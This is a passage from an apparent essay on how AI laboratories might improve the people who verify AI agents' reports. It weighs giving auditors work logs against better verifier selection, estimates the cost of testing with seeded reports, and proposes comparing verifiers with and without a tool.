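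The hardest objection to answer is that the money would be better spent on tools, or on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically. In one study, giving auditors logs of an agent's work raised their accuracy from 54% to 82%. Better selection would be unlikely to raise accuracy that much, so a laboratory whose verifiers still judge reports without logs should provide them before it works on selection. It should also use proofs and automatic tests wherever they can settle a question.

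But somebody has to decide whether a tool works, and the same seeded reports can test both tools and people. The programme is also fairly cheap: at the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid researchers for their ideas, 227 hours of testing would cost about $34,000, although preparing the material would cost more. Researchers' time is scarcer than money, because those who would have to prepare the material are often the people the laboratory most wants as verifiers.

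A laboratory could test whether better verifiers or a new tool would help more before it invests in either. It would give the same reports to its best and its average verifiers, with and without the tool, and compare how many flaws each group found. If average verifiers with the tool found as many flaws as the best ones without it, the laboratory should pay for the tool first.
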